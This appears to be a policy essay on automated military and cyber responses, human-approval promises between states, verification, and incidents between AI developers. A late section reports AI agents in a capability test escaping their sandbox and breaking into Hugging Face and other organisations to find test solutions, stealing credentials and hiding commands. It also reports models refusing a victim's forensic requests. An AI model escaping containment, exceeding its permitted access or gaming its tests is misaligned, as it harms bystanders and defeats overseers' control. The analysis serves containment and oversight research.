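Automating is therefore better whatever the rival does, but this need not be a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides automate their last-ditch defences, neither becomes much less safe, because the guns fire only at objects that come close. When American and Japanese ships automated these defences in the RAND wargame, China only watched.

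People can still decide when to switch such a system on and which speeds, directions and distances count as a threat. This is called pre-authorisation. It can go wrong even when the system is defensive, as was the Patriot that shot down a British Tornado. A ship's captain could reduce the risk by keeping the system on manual control in crowded waters unless an attack seemed likely.

In a fast cyber attack, a state should divide its responses in the same way as a company. An intruder may spread within seconds, so the state should pre-authorise automated isolation of its own systems. Striking the intruder's network can usually wait for human approval, particularly if the state has backups.

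Opposing swarms of armed drones are a harder case. In *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on “killer robots”*, Altmann and Sauer warn about swarms at close range that must fire within seconds or be lost. At that range, automation on both sides is dangerous because a single false alarm that neither side has time to check could start the fighting. Protecting each drone would be expensive, but a commander can keep the swarm further from the enemy's. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers one kilometre in 20 seconds and 60 kilometres in 20 minutes. The extra distance may mean giving up a good position, but it gives a person time to approve the first shot.

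States should also prevent fast defences from triggering larger responses. A ship's gun can fire at a missile automatically without also triggering a strike on the ship or country that launched it. If software links the two actions, no person decides whether to launch the strike, even though there may have been plenty of time to do so.

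## What have states promised, and how can others tell that they mean it?

A wary state should wait for human approval only if it thinks its rival will probably wait too. It has to judge this from what the rival promises and does. Governments have made many promises about nuclear weapons but few about conventional and cyber responses, which they are more likely to automate. Outsiders can check hardly any of these promises.

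### Promises about nuclear weapons

The table gives the main wordings, most of them from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which covers all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea.

| Who and when | Wording | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy |
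| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper for a treaty conference |
| United States, October 2022 | a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Nuclear Posture Review, a policy document |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement after Presidents Biden and Xi met |
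| US Congress, 2024 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | Statement of policy in the annual defence law |
| India, February 2026 | nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Speech in Geneva |
| United States, May 2026 | "in all cases" a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Report to a treaty conference |
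| Russia, May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Report to the same conference, unofficial translation |

None of these promises is part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. France's own 2026 report simply referred back to the 2022 joint paper.

The promises cover different steps in using nuclear weapons. The process begins with information, such as a satellite warning, and ends with officers carrying out an order. The three Western allies promised human involvement in both of these steps. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself, so either country could let an AI assess the warning and draw up the options without breaking its promise. Congress mentioned only the execution. Britain could probably keep its separate promise of political control by having ministers approve a rule in advance.

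The American wording has also changed. The 2022 version required a person for "all actions critical to" the president's decisions, and the 2026 version leaves those words out. Read strictly, the new version might require only one person somewhere in the process. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation. Its drafters may not have intended any change, but a foreign government can't be sure of that.

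Russia told the United Nations in 2024 that it considers human control an important constraint on weapons with AI. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly define them. Russia has an obvious interest in avoiding such commitments, but it is right that the terms lack clear definitions. Kimball (2026) makes the same complaint in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, though he directs the Arms Control Association and wants the promises to be binding.

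In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies that bar their command systems from autonomously starting a decision on nuclear use.

Promises about other weapons are weaker. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, whose first draft included human control over nuclear decisions. The current version omits it, and the effort has stalled under the second Trump administration, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). A separate series of summits on military AI produced a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, which the United States endorsed. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and China did not.

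### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that no major operation should be launched "without a human being involved".

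If Bessent's account is right, this goes well beyond nuclear weapons. But his three versions differ. The first covers every military decision by an AI, so it seems to forbid a ship's gun from firing automatically at a missile. The other two cover only major actions. The third concerns launching an operation, so a person could approve the start and leave every later response to machines. And a supervisor who can only veto an action is arguably "involved" in it, even though the action doesn't need the supervisor's approval.

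No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm it, since Xi's request doesn't mention military decisions. Xi had already used the same phrase in Washington in September, as the headline of Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) shows.

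Trump said at a press conference that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two leaders are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

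A written version would have to define "major". An American bill from 2014, which Patell and Guest discuss, would have required the president to consult Congress before a "significant armed conflict", meaning a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. That definition could miss an attack by autonomous weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. For automated responses, the effect on the other country would be a better measure than duration or troop numbers, and would also cover a cyber attack that shut down its hospitals.

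Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for people, commanders could come to rely on AI under wartime pressure. He also says there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. The two governments could use such scenarios to test a definition by asking whether a person would have had to approve the response in each one.

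### The unilateral steps of 1991

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union went beyond promises and took unilateral steps. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from surface ships and attack submarines. He took strategic bombers off alert, along with 450 missiles already due for retirement. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but didn't wait for an answer.

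Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later. He promised to eliminate the Soviet Union's nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to remove tactical weapons from ships. He took bombers and about 500 land-based missiles off alert, and announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests. By May 1992 the tactical weapons in the other former Soviet republics were back in Russia, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete. By comparison, the START treaty on long-range weapons had taken nine years to negotiate.

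The two sides could move quickly partly because they had nothing to negotiate, including inspections. Neither had to declare how many tactical weapons it had. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock ranged from about 12,000 to more than 20,000, so nobody abroad could work out what share Russia later destroyed. American officials have since accused Russia of leaving some of its promises unfulfilled, but without inspections or agreed numbers they could not establish whether it had.

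Conditions in 1991 were unusually favourable. Many of the weapons had lost their purpose, since Germany had reunited and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, had dissolved. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, both governments worried about who controlled thousands of scattered warheads, which gave the Soviet leadership a reason to collect them. Both countries also kept large long-range forces, which START covered with inspections, so a country that cheated on the tactical weapons would have gained little.

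The initiatives show that a rival can match a unilateral step within days, without a treaty. They are weaker evidence that one side's restraint causes the other's, because both sides had good reasons to take these steps anyway. The same is true of human approval for nuclear launches today, as neither Washington nor Moscow seems to want a machine to decide. Fast conventional and cyber responses are different because armed forces now expect speed to become more valuable, whereas in 1991 they were giving up weapons they no longer needed.

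### Why outsiders can't see an approval rule

States can count each other's missile silos by satellite, but they can't see whether a launcher requires an officer's approval, because that rule consists of software settings and written procedures. Even if an inspector watched an officer approve a test launch, a technician could change the setting the next day.

A thorough inspection would also reveal secrets. Inspectors would need to see the software, and might learn how to disable it. They would find out how long approval takes and what happens if nobody answers, and an attacker who knew this could exploit it by jamming communications. A state could reduce this risk by publishing the rule that a person must approve a response, while keeping secret who that person is and how messages reach them.

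Even full access to one system would not reveal any system the state had not declared. Patell and Guest describe the same problem for powerful AI: a rival would have to be confident that the known systems are safe and that no unknown ones exist. Proof that an officer pressed a button also would not show that the officer had examined the evidence.

Research on verifying AI agreements helps only a little here, because most of it concerns AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking the specialised chips that large training runs need, for example with inspectors and security cameras in data centres. An approval rule needs hardly any computing power, so there is no comparable hardware to track.

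Two of Scher and Thiergart's other methods could also help verify a promise to require human approval. One is a secure area on a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. A weapon's controller could use one to prove that it was running the version of its software that requires approval. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would withstand tampering by a well-resourced state, and the proof wouldn't help if the launcher had a second controller.

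The other method is to use interviews and whistleblower programmes, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be effective for many kinds of claims. It suits an approval rule because the officers who are supposed to approve responses know whether anyone asks them. But an officer who told a foreign government would probably go to prison, so the method would work only if both countries protected such disclosures by law.

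### What would make restraint credible?

Patell and Guest consider a larger version of this problem. In their scenario, other countries fear that the United States will develop AI powerful enough to threaten their survival, and might attack to prevent it. The United States wants to convince them that it would not use its AI that way. Private assurances are weak evidence because they are easy to give without meaning them. Patell and Guest look for measures that require the United States to give something up, or that remove its option to use AI to threaten other countries' survival.

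One type of measure, called tying hands, leaves a state worse off if it breaks its promise. For example, a president who makes a promise in public risks his reputation at home and abroad if he breaks it. Suppose a state would gain 1 point by secretly automating its responses, as in the last section. If others would discover this with probability *d* and impose a penalty *k*, the state keeps its promise when *dk* > 1. The penalty must be above 2 if others would discover half of all breaches, and above 20 if they would discover one in twenty.

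Patell and Guest worry mainly that a penalty might not deter a country that had gained overwhelming power, because it might not care what others thought of it. A country that skips human approval gains only a few minutes and still needs allies and trade, so a modest penalty could deter it if others were likely to notice. The greater difficulty for an approval rule is detecting violations.

Sunk costs are those a state bears now, whatever it does later. They help others judge its sincerity only if a sincere state is willing to bear more than an insincere one. In Patell and Guest's scenario, an aggressive state would gladly bear them, because it has the most to gain from calming its rivals until it is ready. Approval rules have a similar problem. With the payoffs used earlier, a wary state and a tempted state would each gain two points by persuading the rival to wait, so their willingness to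 bear costs would not distinguish them.

Some spending is still informative because it changes what the state will want to do later. Patell and Guest call a cost reducible if the state pays it first and can recover it by behaving in a certain way. A large staff of trained reviewers is a plausible example, since a state recovers the expense only if it lets them review. Backup command links and forces that would survive an attack have a similar effect, because they reduce what the state would lose by waiting. A rival that sees a state build them has some reason to expect that state to wait.

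Foreclosure means making the dangerous action difficult or impossible. Kimball proposes such "firebreaks" in nuclear command systems. For example, AI used for early warning would have no physical connection to the systems that launch weapons. Inspectors could check that no cable exists more easily than they could check a software setting, although they might overlook a hidden radio link.

A government's intentions can also change after it makes a promise, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. The United States endorsed the military AI document in 2024 but declined to sign the one in 2026, under a different president. In a crisis, a government's intentions could change within hours. Regular meetings help a little, because each one gives the rival newer evidence of those intentions. A promise made years ago by people who have left office is much weaker evidence.

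### Published rules, exercises and locks

Publishing the approval rule constrains a government somewhat, because journalists and legislators can compare its conduct with the text. The American directive on autonomous weapons is public, but the government can rewrite it. Kimball considers changeable national policies inadequate and wants legislation and international agreements. Patell and Guest suggest a public process for any change to rules on AI models inside government. An approval rule could have a similar process, such as 30 days' notice before the government weakens it. The government could still change the rule secretly, but more officials would have to take part in the deception.

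Patell and Guest warn that publishing a new version of the American directive might also speed up the competition, by leading rivals to think the United States has new AI capabilities. A government could lower this risk by explaining the change to its rivals beforehand.

Exercises show what a force practises. The United States, the Soviet Union and most European countries agreed in Stockholm in 1986 to announce large exercises in advance and invite observers to the largest. Observers of an exercise with automated systems could time the responses to check a promise of human approval. If a battery fires two seconds after an alarm, nobody can have reviewed the alarm, so the promise was broken. If it fires after ten minutes, a person may have approved, but the delay doesn't prove it because the software may have been set to wait.

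A state that never practises automatic responses will probably be worse at them, so frequent exercises in which humans approve the responses are some evidence of what it would do in war. It could rehearse automatic responses secretly in a simulator, but live exercises are harder to hide. Observers could also check whether the exercises include communications failures and false alarms, because without them officers get little practice in using their judgement.

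The closest precedent for a technical lock is the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without an authorisation code. Patell and Guest point out that these locks restrain individuals, but the armed forces as a whole can still launch. A lock on automatic responses would have the same limit. It could stop a frightened local commander from switching off human approval, but not the government, which would hold the code.

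They also discuss "active shields", weapons that can physically fire only in response to aggression. A country could not use such a weapon to start a war on purpose, which would reassure a rival that feared a surprise attack. But the weapon would rely on its own sensors to detect aggression, so a country that built only active shields could still start an escalation chain by mistake after a false alarm.

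CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* recommends that the United States and China test AI for military decision support before using it, without exchanging models or secret data. The tests would look for a tendency to escalate and for bias against particular countries. They could reduce the number of bad recommendations that reach the person deciding, and a government can agree to them without letting inspectors near a weapon, but they wouldn't verify that a person approves anything.

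### The American-Chinese incident channel

A promise of human approval makes an accident by an automated system look worse. If China has promised that people approve its major military actions, the United States will more readily assume that any Chinese attack was deliberate. The side responsible for an accident therefore needs a way to explain what happened before the other side responds.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American fact sheet doesn't make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and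 who would staff the channel on each side (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said its purpose was for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected the dialogue to cover ways to keep human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

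Earlier hotlines have had mixed results. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up after the Cuban Missile Crisis and used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. The United States and China announced a presidential telephone link in 1998. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after American and Chinese military planes collided near Hainan. China also left a separate defence telephone link unused when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Calls on that link require 48 hours' notice.

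A call that takes 48 hours to arrange can't help an officer who has ten minutes to decide. In the earlier example, a one-in-four chance of ending the exchange by talking during each wait cut the average chain to 4.3 responses. If the other side answers only half the calls, the chance falls to one in eight and the average chain rises to 6.1 responses.

The people who answer also need to understand the incident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a diplomat on night duty could do little more than promise to find out. An engineer might know which system was responsible, whether anyone had stopped it and what traffic the Chinese should block. China would still have to decide whether to believe this, since a deliberate attacker would also call its attack an accident. The explanation would be more convincing if it included details China could check, such as the addresses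 the agent used, or if China then saw the attack stop.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent body with regular meetings and a narrow scope, drawing on the two countries' existing maritime safety consultations. Regular contact would let officials agree on definitions before an emergency. The two governments could also make daily test calls. An unanswered call would warn both sides that the channel might fail in a crisis, though an answered one would not prove that anyone would pick up during a dispute over Taiwan.

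### When an unverified promise helps

A promise can change a wary state's decision even if the state can't verify it. Suppose the state thinks there is a 45% chance that its rival will wait for approval, and would itself wait if that chance were above 50%. Suppose also that 90% of rivals who intend to wait would promise to do so, compared with 60% of those who don't. Once the rival has promised, the chance that it will wait is

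0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.6) = 55%

so the state should wait. If insincere rivals were just as likely to promise, the chance would stay at 45% and the promise would be worthless.

Refusing to promise is also informative. In the same example, a rival that refused would have only a 17% chance of waiting. But governments also refuse for other reasons, such as objections to vague wording or a dislike of multilateral declarations. The American and Chinese refusals in Spain therefore don't show that either country plans to remove people from its decisions.

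The promise helped here because the state was already nearly willing to wait. If being the only side to wait could destroy it, and it needed to be 90% sure that the other side would wait too, raising its confidence from 45% to 55% would not change its decision. Such a state should protect its forces or ask for better evidence. Believing a false promise could also leave it worse off, because it might delay the protection that would have let it wait safely.

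A promise can matter inside the country that makes it, even if foreigners ignore it. Officials can cite it when a contractor offers a fully automatic version of a weapon, and officers can cite it when a superior wants to skip human review. The promise is more useful if the government has turned it into specific orders. The phrase "human control" is too vague to help an officer much, but a rule that someone of a named rank must approve any strike on another country's networks is hard to misread.

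Unverified promises are most believable when a state would gain little by breaking them. A nuclear power whose submarines would survive an attack has little reason to let a machine launch its missiles, so its rivals can reasonably believe it won't. A promise not to automate drone swarms at close range would be hard to believe without inspections, because the side that broke it might destroy the other's swarm in seconds.

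## What changes when the other party is a rival developer?

Two AI developers could start an escalation chain as two states could, for instance if one company's agents broke into the other's network by mistake. But the companies' situation differs from that of states in five ways, most of which make it easier to wait for human approval before striking back.

| | Rival states | Rival developers in one country |
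|---|---|---|
| What one may do to the other | Defend itself by force against an armed attack, or take countermeasures against other unlawful acts | Protect its own systems, refuse service, sue |
| What it stands to lose | Lives, territory, armed forces | Money, customers, trade secrets |
| Common government | None | One set of courts, police and regulators |
| Who can inspect | Intelligence services, and inspectors if a treaty admits them | Courts and regulators, and outside evaluators by invitation |
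| Whether they may agree on restraint | Yes | Only within the limits of competition law |

If one company is American and the other Chinese, each answers to a government, but no court can reliably enforce an order against both.

An attack rarely threatens a company's survival within ten minutes. The company can restore servers from backups and sue for damages later, so it usually resembles the secure state in the earlier payoff tables. Inspection is also easier between companies than between states, though it has limits. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent evaluators can look at a developer's systems and warn about them but can't stop anything.

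### Striking back is usually a crime

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally entering a computer without authorisation. According to Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, a company that breaks into its attacker's computers also violates the Act. Their rule of thumb is that a company can generally act within its own network but takes a legal risk if it acts outside it. For example, it can build a fake website and record the address of any attacker who logs in, but it may be breaking the law if it plants a program that keeps transmitting from the attacker's computer.

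The same boundary applies to AI agents. Raghavan and colleagues describe a defensive agent that treats a computer under an attacker's control as another system to examine, and follows the attacker into a third party's network. Every action it takes there might be on its pre-authorised list and still be illegal. A pre-authorisation should therefore name the systems the agent may act on as well as the actions it may take.

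The law is less clear about AI agents that break into computers without being told to. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) explain in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court has decided how to measure intent in such a case. They think a prosecutor could argue that a company was reckless if it disabled a model's safeguards and left it a route to the internet. They cite a 1991 decision that upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program damaged computers across a network without further direction from him. Intent should be easier to prove for an automatic counterattack, because the company would have designed its software to enter other people's computers.

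Enforcement may also become stricter. A June 2026 executive order directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. California has limited the defences available in lawsuits over AI, according to *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026).

Legal penalties change the waiting test. In the earlier example, a strike on the right party saved the company 500 compared with never responding. If the strike also brings an expected penalty of more than 500, it isn't worthwhile even when the company is certain who attacked it. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, a penalty above 5,000 would be enough to rule it out. A reviewer asked to approve such a strike should therefore refuse and look for a lawful alternative.

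A court order is often the best option. In 2020, Microsoft obtained an emergency order to disable the servers that controlled Trickbot, a criminal network. Companies also use the courts against each other's AI. In March 2026, a federal court barred Perplexity from deploying its browser agent to shop on behalf of Amazon users, as Wu (2026) reports, and an appeals court has been considering how the law applies to such agents, according to Mondaq. Going to court puts the decision in the hands of a judge outside both companies. A court order takes far longer to get than an engineer's approval, so it works only if the company can contain the attack in the meantime.

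The legal restraint could weaken. The Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 aims to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks, although the National Cyber Director has said it is not asking companies to conduct offensive operations. If the government licensed companies to strike back, they would no longer face the penalty, and each would again have to rely on its own reviewer.

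### When competitors may agree to hold back

American competition law, chiefly Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that decides on its own to require human approval makes no agreement, so it avoids this problem. Two developers could also safely promise not to hack each other, since hacking is already illegal.

A joint pause in training or releasing models is riskier, because competitors who agree to sell less, or to sell later, restrict output. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. Developers could argue that a short pause to repair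 a specific danger is different. They could also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object, but a private company could still sue even if the department did not. European Union law has a similar prohibition but exempts agreements that benefit consumers enough and restrict competition no more than necessary.

Sharing warnings is easier because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts competitors from antitrust law when they exchange technical signs of an attack or help each other stop one. For example, two developers can tell each other which server an attack came from. The exemption does not cover sharing future competitive plans, such as when each will release its next model. Raghavan and colleagues noted in May 2026 that the Act was due for renewal later that year.

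If several developers agreed to cut off a competitor, the competitor could also accuse them of an illegal boycott. Each company is usually free to choose its own customers, but a shared list that automatically blocked a rival's accounts at every company would carry this risk.

### Responses that developers can use

A developer can stop its own agents, block an account, end another company's access to its models, warn that company, or report it to the authorities. Only stopping its own agents is containment in every case. Software can suspend an account at once, as with a stolen password, and leave any permanent block to a person.

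Some protections against rivals are already automatic. A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The restriction applies to every user, so nobody has to identify a suspect or approve each case.

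A limit on outgoing data can give a company time for human review during a theft, much as forces that can survive an attack give a state time to decide. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Suppose a thief copies a one-terabyte model at one gigabyte a second. The theft would take about 17 minutes, and if an engineer needed eleven minutes to approve a disconnection, the thief would already have two thirds of the model. At ten megabytes a second, the theft would take about 28 hours, and the thief would have less than 1% after eleven minutes.

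Automatic refusals can also hinder the victim of an attack. After the intrusion described below, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial AI models. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers.

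Such a refusal does little harm on an ordinary day but much more in an emergency. Providers could reduce the harm by offering urgent human review to companies whose identity they have already checked. A developer that uses a competitor's model in its defences should keep a substitute ready, because the model might refuse in an emergency even if nobody decided that it should.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

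In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using an isolated network with some safeguards switched off. AI agents escaped through a software-package service called Artifactory and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their test problems. The table combines OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts.

| 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
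| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning inside the research network. Staff trace it to a test but decide not to stop the test. | |
| 5 July | Staff find that somebody has taken control of Artifactory, and take it offline. | |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents reach the internet through another flaw. | |
| 11 July | | Agents run commands on its servers. |
| 13 July | | Staff cut network access, and the intrusion ends. |
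| 16 July | | It announces the attack without knowing who was responsible. |
| 17 July | It asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected. | |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to stop the tests. | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials and contact the company. | It confirms that its own investigation found the same credentials. |

The first important decision came on 27 June, when the person investigating an alert at OpenAI advised letting the test continue. Under the waiting test, this was a wrongful refusal of containment. Stopping the test that day might not have prevented the later escape, since OpenAI repaired one flaw after the July outage and the agents used another. But OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning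 signs and failed to act on them.

The delay is clearer for the alert on 19 July, which came at 12:03 UTC. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents stole credentials, read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage, gained full control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account. An automatic pause could have prevented most of this. But the alert described unusual requests to a service without identifying the test behind them, so the software would also have needed a way to work out which test to stop. OpenAI says it is building tools to find and halt tests across the company.

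Hugging Face's main difficulty was recognising the attack. Several security tools picked up signs of the intrusion, according to noze, but the company gave the alerts too low a priority and did not connect them while the attack was under way. About 46 hours passed between the agents' first command on its servers and their last recorded action, much of it over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

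The two companies then needed each other's information to understand what had happened. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked for stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation. Until that exchange, Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the break-in, and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not that they had attacked Hugging Face.

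Most of the internal timeline comes from OpenAI's own account. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the agents' behaviour without taking payment, but did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or what OpenAI plans to change.

### Where a counterattack would have landed

If Hugging Face had owned software that automatically attacked the source of an intrusion, the software would have hit another victim. The agents' commands came from a computing environment they had broken into, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents also stored data in another outsider's account, passed messages through public websites, and hid commands in public datasets on Hugging Face, so software that attacked everything involved would have attacked Hugging Face too.

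A destructive strike probably would not have ended the intrusion either. Hugging Face says the agents used many short-lived computing environments and a control system that could move between public services, so they might soon have found a new base. A strike could also have erased evidence. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside environment and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, according to its timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Collecting such logs is lawful with permission from whoever controls the environment, but could be a crime without it.

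If a counterattack had somehow reached OpenAI, its security staff would have seen a real attack from Hugging Face. They didn't yet know that their own agents had attacked first, so they would have had no reason to see it as a response. If OpenAI's defences had also struck back automatically, the exchange could have continued without either company understanding how it had started.

Hugging Face was not a rival frontier developer, so the case is only a partial guide to how rivals would behave. OpenAI was its customer, and both companies had reasons to cooperate. Competitors might suspect each other of stealing model weights or sabotaging a training run, and would hesitate to exchange logs that reveal how their systems work. Hugging Face engineer Adrien Carreira later said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). A competitor would be slower to accept that explanation,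 and could gain customers by publicly rejecting it.

The technical problems would be the same between rivals. An agent can route its attack through outsiders whoever the target is, and the developer responsible may be the last to know. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Cohen and colleagues report that two of them had not noticed. A counterattack could not have protected those two, because nothing had triggered one, so they needed a warning from Anthropic.

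### Waiting, stopping and competing

A developer can usually wait for human approval before acting on a rival's systems, even if the rival doesn't wait. If the rival counterattacks automatically, the developer suffers some harm, but it can disconnect the affected computers at once and restore them later. If the developer does the same, it may also attack a bystander and face prosecution. The law discourages the rival from counterattacking automatically too, so the developer has some reason to expect restraint even if the rival hasn't promised it. That reason is weaker if the rival is abroad or doesn't expect the authorities to find out.

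Containing one's own systems is different, because the agents continue while a person decides. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 11 July, the busiest day of the intrusion, the agents took 7,677 recorded actions, an average of about 160 every half hour.

It would be safer to pause the test at once and give staff the 30 minutes to decide whether to restart it. Suppose half an hour of a real breach does 300 times as much harm as a needless half-hour pause. The automatic pause is then better if more than one alert in about 300 is genuine. A false alarm would be more disruptive in a large training run than in a small test, but the company could save the run's progress and continue from there. OpenAI is moving in this direction by working on a system that ends a test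 if the staff it alerts don't answer within a short time.

This calculation doesn't depend on what a rival does. A breach is just as harmful even if a competitor also reacts slowly to its own breaches. Rivals matter only because frequent pauses slow a company's research and products, which may tempt a company in a race to dismiss doubtful alerts.

That temptation is part of the wider problem of giving up commercial speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company can slow only its own work, so one that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), sets out what would make companies more willing to cooperate on safety. The paper is about how carefully companies develop AI, so it applies to the approval of responses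 only by analogy.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. Each company trusts the others to cooperate, and all of them would benefit greatly if everyone did. A company would lose little by cooperating alone and gain little by exploiting the others' cooperation. Everyone would suffer if nobody cooperated.

With the tempted state's payoffs, trust alone can't make a company hold back. Suppose customers or regulators penalise careless companies, so that the value of racing against a cautious rival falls from 4 to 2.5. Holding back together is then worth more, at 3, and a company should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two thirds. If insurance or loyal customers also raise the value of holding back alone from 1 to 1.5, the threshold falls to one half. If a race would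 also damage the whole industry, so that both racing is worth 1.5 instead of 2, holding back is better whenever there is any chance that the rival will hold back too.

Regulators can change these payoffs for both companies at once, which no authority can do for two rival states. Companies can also improve some of them without an agreement, for instance by publishing how they handle incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend starting there because a company can do it alone, without slowing down.

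### When a government sees a company as part of a state

If a government regards a foreign developer as an arm of a rival state, an accident between companies could set off escalation between governments, which have weapons and no common court. Schneier writes that if a Chinese company's model had broken into Hugging Face, it would have been an international crisis.

Such a belief can be dangerous even if it is wrong. Patell and Guest cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American state power after its AlphaGo system mastered the board game Go. The connection has some basis, since the US Department of Defense has awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

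The July incident also shows how one government could mislead another in good faith. If China had been the victim and had asked Washington on 17 July whether American agents were responsible, an official could have asked OpenAI and passed on an honest but mistaken denial. The United States would have had to correct it three days later, and China might have taken the first answer for a lie. It would be better for the official to say that the companies are checking their records and to give a time for the next reply.

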